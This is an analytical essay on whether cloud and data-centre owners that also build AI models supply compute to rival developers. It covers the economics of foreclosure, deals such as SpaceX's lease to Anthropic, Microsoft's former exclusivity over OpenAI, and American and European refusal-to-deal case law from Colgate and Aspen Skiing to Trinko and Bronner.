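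Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in May that the short commitment "was our request, not Anthropic's" and that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back" (both quoted in capefearadvisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). According to the prospectus, SpaceX can reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needs to.

A lease like this is good evidence that SpaceX wanted to rent to a competitor in 2026, but weaker evidence that it will want to in 2028. In Besanson's two-period model, the owner treats rivals well only until they depend on it. Ninety days is a short time to replace hundreds of thousands of GPUs when supply is tight. Anthropic has some protection because it also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and because SpaceX would lose much income if it ended the lease.

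### Why a company that is behind rents more readily

SpaceX had little to gain from refusing Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models because of delays in connecting it to its other data centres and a mismatch of chips. The first version of the prospectus described the lease as a way to make money from "unused compute capacity", but the amended version refers only to "a portion of the compute capacity".

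Grok was also losing ground. Musk told staff in August that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. If Anthropic had run out of chips, many of its customers would probably have gone to OpenAI or Google.

An owner gains from refusing a rival only if it would win enough of the customers the rival loses. The share it needs is the same for every owner, but a weak competitor is less likely to win that much. Suppose an owner would make $6 billion a year in profit by renting to a rival, and that without the capacity the rival would lose customers worth $20 billion a year. Refusing then pays only if the owner would win more than 30% of those customers. A leading AI company that expected to win 40% would refuse, while a company that expected to win 5% would be $5 billion a year better off renting.

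SpaceX's conduct fits this calculation, so it doesn't refute the foreclosure argument, but it undermines the simpler claim that owners who compete with their customers can't be trusted to supply them. The calculation could change if Grok caught up, and SpaceX has kept the right to respond if that happens.

### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply

Google is a harder test because its Gemini models are among the best. Yet in October 2025 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. The companies valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to provide more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Google also rents TPUs to Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

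Microsoft and Amazon each sell computing to a developer usually associated with the other. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to contract for up to a gigawatt more. The same month, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon had grown to 5 gigawatts by May 2026.

| Owner and customer | Capacity | Price | Length and notice |
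|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX to Anthropic, May 2026 | About 325,000 GPUs | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029, 90 days' notice after three months |
| SpaceX to Google, June 2026 | About 110,000 GPUs | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029, 90 days' notice after 2026 |
| Google to Anthropic, October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs | Tens of billions of dollars | Not announced |
| Microsoft to Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to 1 gigawatt beyond the first purchase | $30 billion for the first purchase | Not announced |
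| Amazon to OpenAI, November 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | $38 billion | Seven years, notice not announced |

Most of these suppliers also own part of the customer. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of it in early 2025. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of their deal. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. An owner with a stake in a rival loses less when the rival succeeds, so these deals are weak evidence of how it would treat a developer with no shares to offer.

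Google's 14% stake in Anthropic can explain only part of why it supplies a rival. If a customer moves from Gemini to Claude and is equally profitable for both companies, the stake returns to Google at most 14 cents of each dollar it loses. Google's main reasons must be the rent and the likelihood that Anthropic would find other chips if Google refused. The lease between SpaceX and Anthropic is better evidence of whether owners willingly supply rivals, because neither company announced an investment in the other.

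SpaceX made a different deal with Cursor, which makes AI coding software. In April 2026 it agreed to supply Cursor with GPUs and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX had dropped the option, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees. Cursor got the GPUs, but it stopped being an independent customer four months later, when SpaceX completed the purchase in mid-August, according to Gizmodo.

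### Small developers

All these customers are rich or have rich backers. Reflection's lease, the smallest of the SpaceX deals, costs $1.8 billion a year, roughly ten times as much as the 10,000 accelerators the start-up in the earlier example wanted. A large developer, unlike a small one, can also threaten to take billions of dollars to another cloud.

Small customers can rent a few GPUs by the hour from any large cloud when some are free. A start-up that wants thousands of them close together for months has to negotiate, and the public rarely learns what happens. A Federal Trade Commission report that Ramzanali cites describes one of the few known cases, in which a hyperscaler gave its large AI partner priority over a start-up. Companies like to announce deals but almost never announce refusals, so the public record may make owners look more willing than they are.

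Large leases could leave less capacity for small developers to rent. But SpaceX wasn't offering Colossus 1 to start-ups before Anthropic leased it, so that lease didn't reduce the capacity available to them.

### Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI

Microsoft used to have two exclusive rights over OpenAI. It was OpenAI's only cloud provider, so it could stop OpenAI from renting chips elsewhere, which also kept Amazon and Google from winning a huge customer. Microsoft was also the only cloud company allowed to sell OpenAI's models to developers, which gave it an advantage over rival clouds. Each right could weaken a competitor, though neither amounted to refusing chips to a competing AI developer.

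Microsoft's exclusive partnership with OpenAI seems to have begun in 2019. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) traces it to Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion that year, and Microsoft itself announced an "exclusive computing partnership" in July 2019. However, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) says Microsoft became the exclusive cloud provider four years later.

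Microsoft's exclusive supply of computing capacity to OpenAI ended in stages. In June 2024 OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres as an extension of Azure, with Microsoft's agreement. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to provide new capacity before going to another company. OpenAI then signed contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and OpenAI announced its contract with Amazon within a week.

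Microsoft's exclusive right to sell the models lasted longer. By early 2026 OpenAI had cloud deals with both Amazon and Google, but those companies still couldn't offer their customers the programming interface through which developers use OpenAI's main models (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Under the agreement as revised on 27 April 2026, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

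Azure still gets some preference. OpenAI's products will appear there first unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. A rival cloud may therefore have to wait, and the announced pact doesn't specify how long.

Microsoft and OpenAI ended the exclusivity by negotiation, as opponents of regulation can fairly point out. But Microsoft had by then been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute for five and a half years, during which OpenAI went from a little-known laboratory to the best-known company in AI. ChatGPT subscribers later sued Microsoft over the arrangement. OpenAI also had far more bargaining power than an ordinary start-up, yet it still promised a very large sum to end Microsoft's right of first refusal.

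The order in which Microsoft gave up its rights fits the economic theory quite well. Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI, about 27% after October 2025, so it would have hurt itself by keeping OpenAI short of chips. Keeping the right to sell OpenAI's models hurt Microsoft less and gave Azure an advantage over Amazon and Google, and Microsoft kept that right 15 months longer.

### Whose work comes first when chips are scarce

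Owners also decide how to divide new chips between customers and their own products. On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company first meets demand for its own applications, such as the Copilot assistants, then provides for research and product development, and gives the remainder to Azure. She said Azure's growth, which was 39%, would have been above 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came into service in the previous two quarters. She didn't say how far above 40%, so her remark doesn't show how much capacity Azure's customers went without.

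Pichai has said that Google puts DeepMind's frontier research first. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and Anthropic's lease. According to an account of the New York Times report, Musk told staff that what matters is how much money each chip earns. Under that rule, SpaceX would have to give Anthropic priority over Grok whenever Anthropic paid more. Amazon is under pressure too, and in August it told its cloud engineers to waste less ordinary processor time, according to The Information's *SpaceX Nears $60B Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

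Microsoft, like Google, favours its own products, but this isn't evidence that either singles out its rivals. When Microsoft gives GPUs to Copilot, fewer are left for all of Azure's customers, including banks and retailers that don't sell AI. An owner with no wish to hurt anyone would do the same if it expected to earn more from its own product.

Google also shows that an owner can put its own work first and still supply a rival on a large scale. In 2026 it was providing TPUs to Anthropic while renting GPUs from SpaceX to serve its own customers. It evidently preferred paying a competitor for chips to taking back the ones Anthropic was using, though its contract with Anthropic may have left it no choice.

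An owner may refuse a customer both because it is a rival and because capacity is short. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a coding start-up, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that compute was short and Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access. The shortage could hardly have ended within a month, so the identity of the buyer must have mattered. Anthropic was refusing to sell access to a model rather than to rent out chips, but the owner of a data centre could give the same explanation.

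### Telling a refusal from a shortage

An investigator would need the owner's records of who asked for accelerators, how many they wanted, what they offered to pay and what they got. Even with those records, comparing how often rivals and other customers were refused can mislead. Suppose an owner treats both groups alike but fills 80% of small orders and only 20% of large ones, because large blocks of accelerators are scarce. If rivals place large orders more often than other customers do, they will be refused more often too.

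| Orders filled | Small orders | Large orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Other customers | 80 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 90 of 150 (60%) |

The owner fills almost twice as large a share of other customers' orders as of rivals' orders, but only because AI developers tend to want large clusters. The investigator would have to compare orders of similar size, length and credit risk. If rivals still did worse, the shortage alone wouldn't explain the difference.

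Rejected offers would be better evidence. If the owner turned down a rival's bid and then rented the same chips to someone else for less, it gave up money. It might have had an innocent reason, such as doubt that the rival could pay for three years, but it would have to explain the refusal. A similar test for chips the owner kept would require estimating what its own product earned from them, and that estimate would be much easier to dispute.

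An investigator could also follow customers who became competitors, because they launched an AI product or because a competitor bought them, and check whether their waiting times or prices got worse compared with those of similar customers. An owner that refused rivals only because it had run out of chips should start accepting them again, along with everyone else, when the shortage eases.

Owners already hold most of these records but have little reason to publish them, and customers who depend on a supplier may not want to complain. The public learned about Windsurf's case because its chief executive, Varun Mohan, protested on social media.

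## What American courts have required

American courts start from the rule that a business may choose its customers. The Supreme Court stated the rule in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), after the government prosecuted a soap maker over its refusal to sell to shops that cut its prices. The justices added that the seller must not be trying to create or maintain a monopoly, and later courts have argued mostly about what that qualification covers.

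Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 bans a company from monopolising a market or trying to, although a monopoly won by selling a better product is legal. If one hyperscaler turned a start-up away, the start-up would normally sue under Section 2, because Section 1 requires an agreement and the hyperscaler would have acted alone.

### Bridges, power lines and ski lifts

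The oldest exception comes from St Louis, where trains could cross the Mississippi only by two railway bridges and a ferry. A group of railways bought all three. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court found that it wasn't practical for other railways to build their own way into the city. It let the owners keep the crossings if they admitted any other railway as a co-owner on fair terms and served railways that didn't want to join. These owners were competitors who had combined, so the case is a weak precedent against a single company that built its own data centres. It would apply more directly if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had together bought the only site with enough electricity for large data centres.

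*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) involved a single company, which supplied electricity to 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Some towns wanted to run their own local systems and buy power elsewhere, but they needed Otter Tail's long-distance lines to receive it. The company refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry other companies' power to them. The Supreme Court held, four to three, that Otter Tail had illegally used its lines to keep its monopoly over local customers.

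Ten years later a federal appeals court in Chicago set out a test in *MCI v. AT&T*. MCI sold long-distance calls, which had to begin and end on local telephone lines that AT&T owned, and AT&T sold long-distance calls too. The court said an owner must share an essential facility if four conditions hold:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
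3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met the test but ended up with much less than the first jury awarded. That jury set damages at $600 million, which the law triples. The appeals court upheld only part of the verdict, and a second jury set damages at $37.8 million before tripling.

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four and divided the revenue. Aspen Skiing then demanded that Highlands accept a lower fixed share, and ended the joint ticket when Highlands refused. Highlands tried to buy Aspen Skiing's lift tickets at full retail price for its own package, but Aspen Skiing wouldn't sell them. Highlands'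 share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for Highlands without using the essential-facility test. Aspen Skiing had refused to sell to Highlands at the normal price and had no convincing business reason for refusing, so the jury could conclude that it was giving up money to hurt its rival. If a cloud company rejected a rival's higher bid, that would be the same kind of evidence.

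### How the Trinko judgment narrowed the exceptions

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court made these exceptions much harder to use. Curtis Trinko's law firm bought telephone service from AT&T, which leased local lines from Verizon. The firm claimed that Verizon filled rivals' orders late to drive away their customers. Verizon had already paid $13 million to its competitors and the government over the delays, but the Court ruled that the firm had no claim under the Sherman Act.

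Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion put *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. The company in that case had once cooperated voluntarily with a rival, then refused to sell it something it sold to the public. Verizon had leased parts of its network only because the Telecommunications Act required it to, so its reluctance revealed little about its motives. Scalia also noted that the Supreme Court had never recognised the essential-facility doctrine, which lower courts had developed, and he left open whether it should.

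He gave several reasons for caution. Compulsory sharing may discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, as in the earlier example of the data centre with a capped price. It would also make judges "central planners" who set prices, quantities and other terms. Companies that must negotiate with their competitors may find it easier to collude. A court might also mistake ordinary competition for abuse, especially if it had to sort through thousands of technical disputes about orders.

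Most of these reasons apply to computing capacity at least as strongly as to telephone lines. Accelerators lose value quickly, and a judge would struggle to decide how many a start-up needs. But Scalia also relied on a regulator's existing power to compel Verizon to share. No American agency has comparable power over cloud companies, so antitrust law would fill a gap, but a court that ordered sharing would have to supervise it without a regulator's help.

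*Trinko* is a particular problem for advocates who expect platforms to foreclose rivals through slow or inferior service. The Court treated Verizon's late deliveries as a refusal to deal and judged them no more strictly than an outright refusal. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), it applied similar reasoning to prices, holding that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals has no duty to offer them a price they can profit from. A hyperscaler that could lawfully refuse to serve the start-up could therefore usually also charge it more or make it wait longer. Congress could change this rule, as Ramzanali's draft bill would.

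### A start-up's claim under the four-part test

If the start-up that was refused 10,000 accelerators sued the hyperscaler in a court that still applies the *MCI* test, the start-up would have to prove all four parts.

The hyperscaler would have to be a monopolist, and no large owner of computing capacity appears to be one in the market as a whole. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly not enough. Courts still use those figures as a rough guide. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Amazon's share of cloud revenue is 26%.

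The start-up could ask the court to define a narrower market. If only four clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators were available to rent next year, and one company owned three of them, it would have 75% of that market. But a start-up that needs 10,000 accelerators isn't confined to clusters that large. The developers who could most plausibly claim to face a monopolist are the largest ones, who also have the most bargaining power.

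A customer that can't easily leave its cloud might have a better argument. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that Kodak might have monopoly power over parts for its own copiers, even if it faced plenty of competition in selling them. A developer that tuned its code to Amazon's Trainium chips could argue something similar if Amazon later raised its prices. Later courts have mostly limited *Kodak* to customers who couldn't foresee the change when they bought. AI developers usually negotiate their contracts and think about switching in advance, so many would find it hard to prove that they couldn't foresee a price increase.

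The second part of the test asks whether a competitor could reasonably duplicate the facility. It isn't enough that this start-up can't afford to. CoreWeave, Oracle and SpaceX have all built large clusters, which suggests that others can. A shortage helps the start-up's case more the longer it lasts. A judge would probably expect the start-up to wait out a three-month shortage, but if no supplier could deliver for three years, it could reasonably argue that nobody can duplicate the facility in time to compete.

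Denial is the easiest part to prove if the hyperscaler refuses outright. If it offers a place in a long queue or quotes a very high price, the start-up has to show that the offer amounts to a refusal. *Trinko* makes that harder, because Scalia wrote that the doctrine applies only where access is unavailable, and Verizon's rivals had some access.

The hyperscaler would probably rely most on the last part, feasibility. AT&T could connect MCI's calls without disconnecting its own customers, but a cloud company whose chips are all in use can serve the start-up only by taking chips from someone else. A federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar conflict in *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), in which a group hoping to start a football team wanted to share the stadium of the city's existing team. The court said that a company needn't share a facility if sharing would be impractical or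 would keep it from serving its own customers adequately. Accelerators often run day and night, unlike a stadium that a football team uses for only a few games a year.

### Why internal capacity is harder to reach

The start-up would have an even weaker claim to the chips in the hyperscaler's own laboratory, because the owner has never sold access to them. In *Trinko*, Scalia noted that Otter Tail was already carrying power for some customers when it refused others. The parts of the telephone network Verizon's rivals wanted, by contrast, existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon", which had to go to considerable trouble and expense to offer them to outsiders. Google would likewise have to prepare its internal TPUs for outside use, deciding what security to provide, which software to support and what to charge, and a judge would have no past transactions to use as a guide.

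The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was more explicit in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), where it described three features of *Aspen Skiing*. The company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason for doing so was to sacrifice short-term benefits for higher profits from excluding competitors, and it was already selling the same product to similar customers. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind the federal courts in California and Washington State, where Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters.

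A claim to internal capacity would normally fail on all three. The owner has no arrangement to end and no similar customer, and it hasn't clearly sacrificed anything. Suppose the start-up offers $170 million a year for 10,000 accelerators. If the hyperscaler rents them to an equally reliable bank for $150 million instead, it gives up $20 million and would need to explain why. If it gives them to its own laboratory and expects to earn $200 million, it has an ordinary business reason. That is still true if the laboratory earns only $100 million, because an honest forecasting mistake doesn't violate the Sherman Act.

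| What the owner did | Closest case | Strength of the start-up's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Served the start-up for years, then cut it off and rejected its normal price | *Aspen Skiing* | Fairly strong if the owner is a monopolist |
| Rents similar chips to others but has never served the start-up | *Otter Tail* | Uncertain, especially after *Qualcomm* |
| Has never rented the chips to anyone | *Trinko* | Very weak |

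This distinction may give owners a bad incentive. A company that never opens its data centre to outsiders is safer in court than one that rents it out and later stops. A cautious lawyer might tell Meta to think carefully before selling compute to competitors. The 90-day notice period in SpaceX's lease to Anthropic reduces the legal risk to SpaceX. If SpaceX ended the lease because it needed the chips for Grok, Anthropic could hardly show that excluding a competitor was the only conceivable reason.

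American law therefore probably allows Google to put DeepMind first when it allocates new chips. A court might rule differently if Google had a monopoly over some kind of computing and cut off a long-standing customer while still serving everyone else.

### Subspace v. Amazon Web Services

A case against Amazon's cloud business has tested some of these rules. Subspace sold a service that improved the delivery of internet traffic, which matters especially for real-time multiplayer games. It wanted "peering", a direct connection between its network and Amazon's. Subspace accused Amazon of refusing such connections and illegally driving it and similar companies out of business, according to MLex's *Subspace files third amended US antitrust complaint against Amazon Web Services* (2026). The dispute was over network connections rather than computing capacity.

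On 22 December 2025 the judge found that Subspace had adequately alleged a refusal to deal. At that stage judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the judge didn't decide whether Amazon had done anything wrong. But the ruling means that *Trinko* hasn't made it impossible to bring such claims against a cloud company.

The judge dismissed the antitrust claims anyway, for reasons that would also trouble an AI developer. To prove attempted monopolisation, a plaintiff must show harmful conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a "dangerous probability" that the attempt will succeed. The judge held that a 40% market share didn't show such a probability. However, in *Rebel Oil v. Atlantic Richfield* (1995), the Ninth Circuit said that 44% can be enough if newcomers face high barriers and existing competitors can't expand. A developer could argue that cloud companies can't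 expand quickly when chips are scarce, but it would be starting from Amazon's 26% of cloud revenue unless it persuaded the court to accept a narrower market.

Subspace had also failed to allege specific intent, which means an aim to control prices or destroy competition. Merely wanting to win customers from a rival is not enough. A hyperscaler that refused to rent accelerators to a rival during a shortage would say it wanted the chips for its own work.

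The judge let Subspace file a new complaint, which it did on 21 January 2026. It alleged a monopoly over hosting competitive real-time multiplayer games, a much narrower market in which Amazon's share is presumably larger. In April, Subspace was opposing Amazon's motion to dismiss that complaint too, according to MLex's *Subspace says Amazon must face US antitrust claims over cloud computing* (2026). It argued that the difficulty of switching clouds protects Amazon's position and that Subspace's technology would have made cloud providers compete harder for game developers.

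The software company Celonis, which analyses the records that businesses keep in SAP's software, has got further in its lawsuit against SAP. Celonis alleges that SAP began restricting outside companies' access to those records after buying one of Celonis's competitors in 2021. In October 2025 a federal court in California let most of Celonis's antitrust claims go ahead, according to Fenwick's *Cracks in the Data Door*. A cloud company that bought an AI developer and then gave that developer's competitors worse access to its computing capacity would invite a similar lawsuit. But a start-up that had never been its customer couldn't show that its own access had got worse.

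### Bryant v. Microsoft

In October 2025, eleven people who had paid for ChatGPT sued Microsoft over the years when it was OpenAI's only cloud provider. Bathaee Dunne LLP's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Microsoft used the exclusive contract to limit the computing power available to ChatGPT while preparing its own assistant, Copilot. The shortage allegedly made ChatGPT slower and more expensive and delayed new features. Because the subscribers challenged a contract, their claim could come under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and they didn't have to show that Microsoft had a duty to supply a rival.

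The subscribers relied heavily on events in 2025. Early that year the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war, yet OpenAI still charged developers up to 200 times as much as its competitors for the same amount of text. In June, according to the subscribers, Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google, and OpenAI's price immediately fell by 80%. Their lawyers called this a "natural experiment".

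The 80% price cut has serious flaws as an experiment. OpenAI had already been using Oracle's data centres for a year, with Microsoft's agreement, and it attributed the cut to better software for running the model. The cut also applied to developers who paid by the amount of text, while the plaintiffs had bought subscriptions. A subscription cost about $20 a month in February 2023 and still did when they sued. The plaintiffs would therefore have to show that the subscription should have become cheaper or that the service was worse than it would otherwise have been, and both are harder to measure than a price cut.

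Microsoft replied in December 2025 that the lawsuit lacked both facts and economic sense. It also argued that the subscribers were trying to avoid an arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms of use, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. At a hearing in April, it called their injury indirect and speculative, as Miller reported in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026). The subscribers' theory requires a long chain of events, in which Microsoft held back chips, OpenAI responded by raising prices or lowering quality, and subscribers lost money as a result. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also counts against the theory.

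In September 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Law360 describes the case as trimmed, so some of the subscribers' other claims apparently survive. No court has decided whether Microsoft kept OpenAI short of chips, because the judge dismissed the claim before any trial.

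The subscribers had asked for triple damages and "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025). That would have been a form of structural separation. But later in the month the subscribers sued, Microsoft gave up its remaining priority over OpenAI's new computing contracts, which weakened the case for a forward-looking order. OpenAI, which had the most direct interest in getting more chips, negotiated with Microsoft instead of suing it.

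### Sharing as a remedy after a violation

A court has more freedom to order sharing once it has found that a company broke the law, because it can then try to undo the damage as well as stop the conduct. After Microsoft lost its case over Windows, for example, a 2002 judgment required it to license the technical rules Windows uses to communicate with servers, so that rivals' server software could also work with Windows.

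In the most important recent example, a federal court in Washington ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. These exclusive contracts covered about half of all American searches. A year later, in *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) decided what Google must do to remedy the violation.

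Mehta banned the exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine. Only "qualified competitors" can receive the data. Google must also sell them search results and text advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. AI companies can qualify, because Mehta wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over to generative AI. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee helps enforce it.

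He justified the data sharing on the principle that a company shouldn't keep the "fruits" of its violation. Search engines improve by learning from what people search for and which results they choose. The exclusive contracts brought Google a lot of this information and kept it from rivals, so sharing it would take away part of an advantage Google gained illegally.

The same principle limits the remedy. Google had also built an excellent search engine, and Mehta matched the orders to the harm the contracts had caused. He narrowed the data Google must share, left out advertising data and refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He rejected a ban on self-preferencing because he found no legal or factual basis for it. He also declined to give website publishers more control over how Google uses their content. In a separate dispute, a federal judge dismissed two publishers' lawsuits over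 AI search in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

Eighteen scholars had urged Mehta not to order any data sharing. Their brief, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Law & Economics Scholars Amicus to US District Court*, called the government's proposal an "unprecedented" duty to deal that conflicted with *Trinko*. The government wanted Google to hand over a very wide range of data, software and other intellectual property, much of it at marginal cost, and Mehta's narrower order partly met the scholars' objection. Their broader argument is less convincing, because *Trinko* concerned whether Verizon had violated the Sherman Act, whereas the court had already found that Google had. But their concern about investment still applies after a violation, since a company forced to share what it builds next may build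 less.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in the data-sharing and search-supply orders during the appeal. The government filed its own appeal in February.

An American court has gone further than Mehta, though with the company's consent. In 1982 AT&T settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, which then had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. The settlement combined separation with a non-discrimination duty, much as Narechania and Sitaraman want for the cloud. The government had spent years preparing a case that AT&T was abusing a monopoly over local lines, and it has no comparable case against a cloud company.

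Before ordering a hyperscaler to share accelerators as a remedy, a court would have to find a violation that helped the company acquire them. Suppose a hyperscaler had illegally used exclusive contracts with a chip maker to keep 100,000 accelerators from its competitors, and had bought another million in the ordinary way. A judge who followed Mehta's reasoning could end the contracts and perhaps make the company offer competitors up to 100,000 accelerators. An order covering the other million would be much harder to justify. A sharing order would also burden a hyperscaler more than it burdens Google, because Google can keep using its search data after giving competitors a copy, while a hyperscaler can't use an accelerator when a competitor is using it at full capacity.

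## What European courts have required

European courts also let most businesses choose their customers, but they make more exceptions for powerful companies than American courts do. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets this as giving them a "special responsibility" not to distort competition.

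The start-up that couldn't get 10,000 accelerators would therefore have to prove that the hyperscaler is dominant. Since its *AKZO* judgment of 1991, the Court has presumed dominance at a market share of 50%, and EU judges later upheld a finding of dominance against British Airways, whose share was just under 40%. Amazon has 26% of worldwide cloud revenue, so the start-up would need to define a narrower market here too. It could instead allege collective dominance, in which several companies behave as one. But hyperscalers negotiate their largest contracts in private, and companies have trouble coordinating when they can't see each other's terms.

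If the start-up proved dominance, it could turn to new guidance on what counts as abuse. On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first guidelines on illegal exclusion of rivals by dominant companies, and it has since withdrawn its 2009 guidance (European Commission, *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, 2026). The Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) summarise the case law but don't bind the courts. The Commission's 2024 draft relied more heavily on presumptions of harm, which it softened after criticism, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*. In *Competing Too Well* (2026), Abbott objects that the Commission still has considerable room to decide when hard competition becomes illegal exclusion.

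### The Bronner test

The strictest European test comes from *Oscar Bronner* (1998), a dispute over newspaper delivery. Oscar Bronner's company, which published Der Standard, wanted to pay its competitor Mediaprint to deliver the paper. Der Standard had 3.6% of Austria's daily newspaper circulation, and Mediaprint's two newspapers had 46.8%. Mediaprint also ran the only nationwide service that brought papers to subscribers' homes early in the morning. The post usually came too late to be a good alternative. Mediaprint argued that it had invested heavily in the service and didn't have room for every Austrian newspaper.

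The Court held that a refusal like Mediaprint's is an abuse only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asked for access.
2. The owner has no objective justification for it.
3. The service is indispensable, meaning that it has no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner failed because the delivery service was not indispensable. Publishers could also sell their papers by post and through shops and kiosks, even if these suited some papers less well. Nothing made it impossible or unreasonably difficult for other publishers to set up a second delivery service, alone or together.

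Bronner argued that Der Standard had too few subscribers to support its own delivery service. The Court answered that he would at least have to show that a second service wouldn't be economically viable for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's, so a company can't demand access just because it is small. Suppose a nationwide service costs €20 million a year and each subscriber contributes €100 a year towards it, so it needs 200,000 subscribers to break even. A paper with 40,000 subscribers couldn't support one. But if papers as large as Mediaprint's have 500,000, a second service would be viable, and the first isn't indispensable.

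### Whether compute is indispensable

The start-up would probably lose under *Bronner*, though this is an inference from how the test might apply to accelerators. The start-up can't afford to build a large data centre, but the Court would ask whether a company of the hyperscaler's size could build another one. CoreWeave, Oracle and SpaceX have built large data centres. The Court might also ask why several start-ups couldn't build one together.

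If the start-up could rent capacity elsewhere, that would count against it. Under the Commission's guidelines, an input normally isn't indispensable if a substitute exists, even a less advantageous one. A developer that could move from Trainium chips to Nvidia GPUs for $1.2 million, as in the earlier example, would have a substitute.

A long shortage would help the start-up's case, as it would in America, because the time needed to duplicate an input is relevant under the guidelines. But the test is hard to apply to a general shortage, because when five clouds are full, none of them alone controls access to the market. The start-up would struggle to explain why one owner should make room rather than the other four.

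The start-up would also have to show that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from it. Surviving in a small niche wouldn't defeat its claim. But a company that trains its model six months late, or trains a smaller one, may still be an effective competitor.

In a note to the OECD in November 2025, the European Union described GPUs as "almost indispensable" because of the chip shortage and the growth of AI. The remark concerned the products of dominant chip suppliers. It doesn't settle the legal question for cloud companies, because a start-up that can't do without GPUs may still be able to rent them from several clouds.

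### Bad terms and favouritism

The Court has not required indispensability when a dominant company supplies its rivals but treats them badly. Slovak Telekom owned most of Slovakia's local telephone lines, and the national regulator had ordered it to lease them to competitors. The Commission fined the company in 2014 after finding that it had withheld information about its network and set unfair terms. In 2021 the Court ruled that the Commission didn't have to prove that the lines were indispensable. An order to improve the terms of access interferes less with a company's freedom than an order to accept a new customer, and the regulator's order had already left Slovak Telekom no choice about whether to give access.

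American courts treat similar conduct more leniently, as *Trinko* shows. In Europe, a dominant cloud company that accepted the start-up's order and then delivered the chips late could be liable even if CoreWeave had chips to rent. The Commission's guidelines list slow answers to access requests and delays in negotiating or signing contracts as examples of possible abuse.

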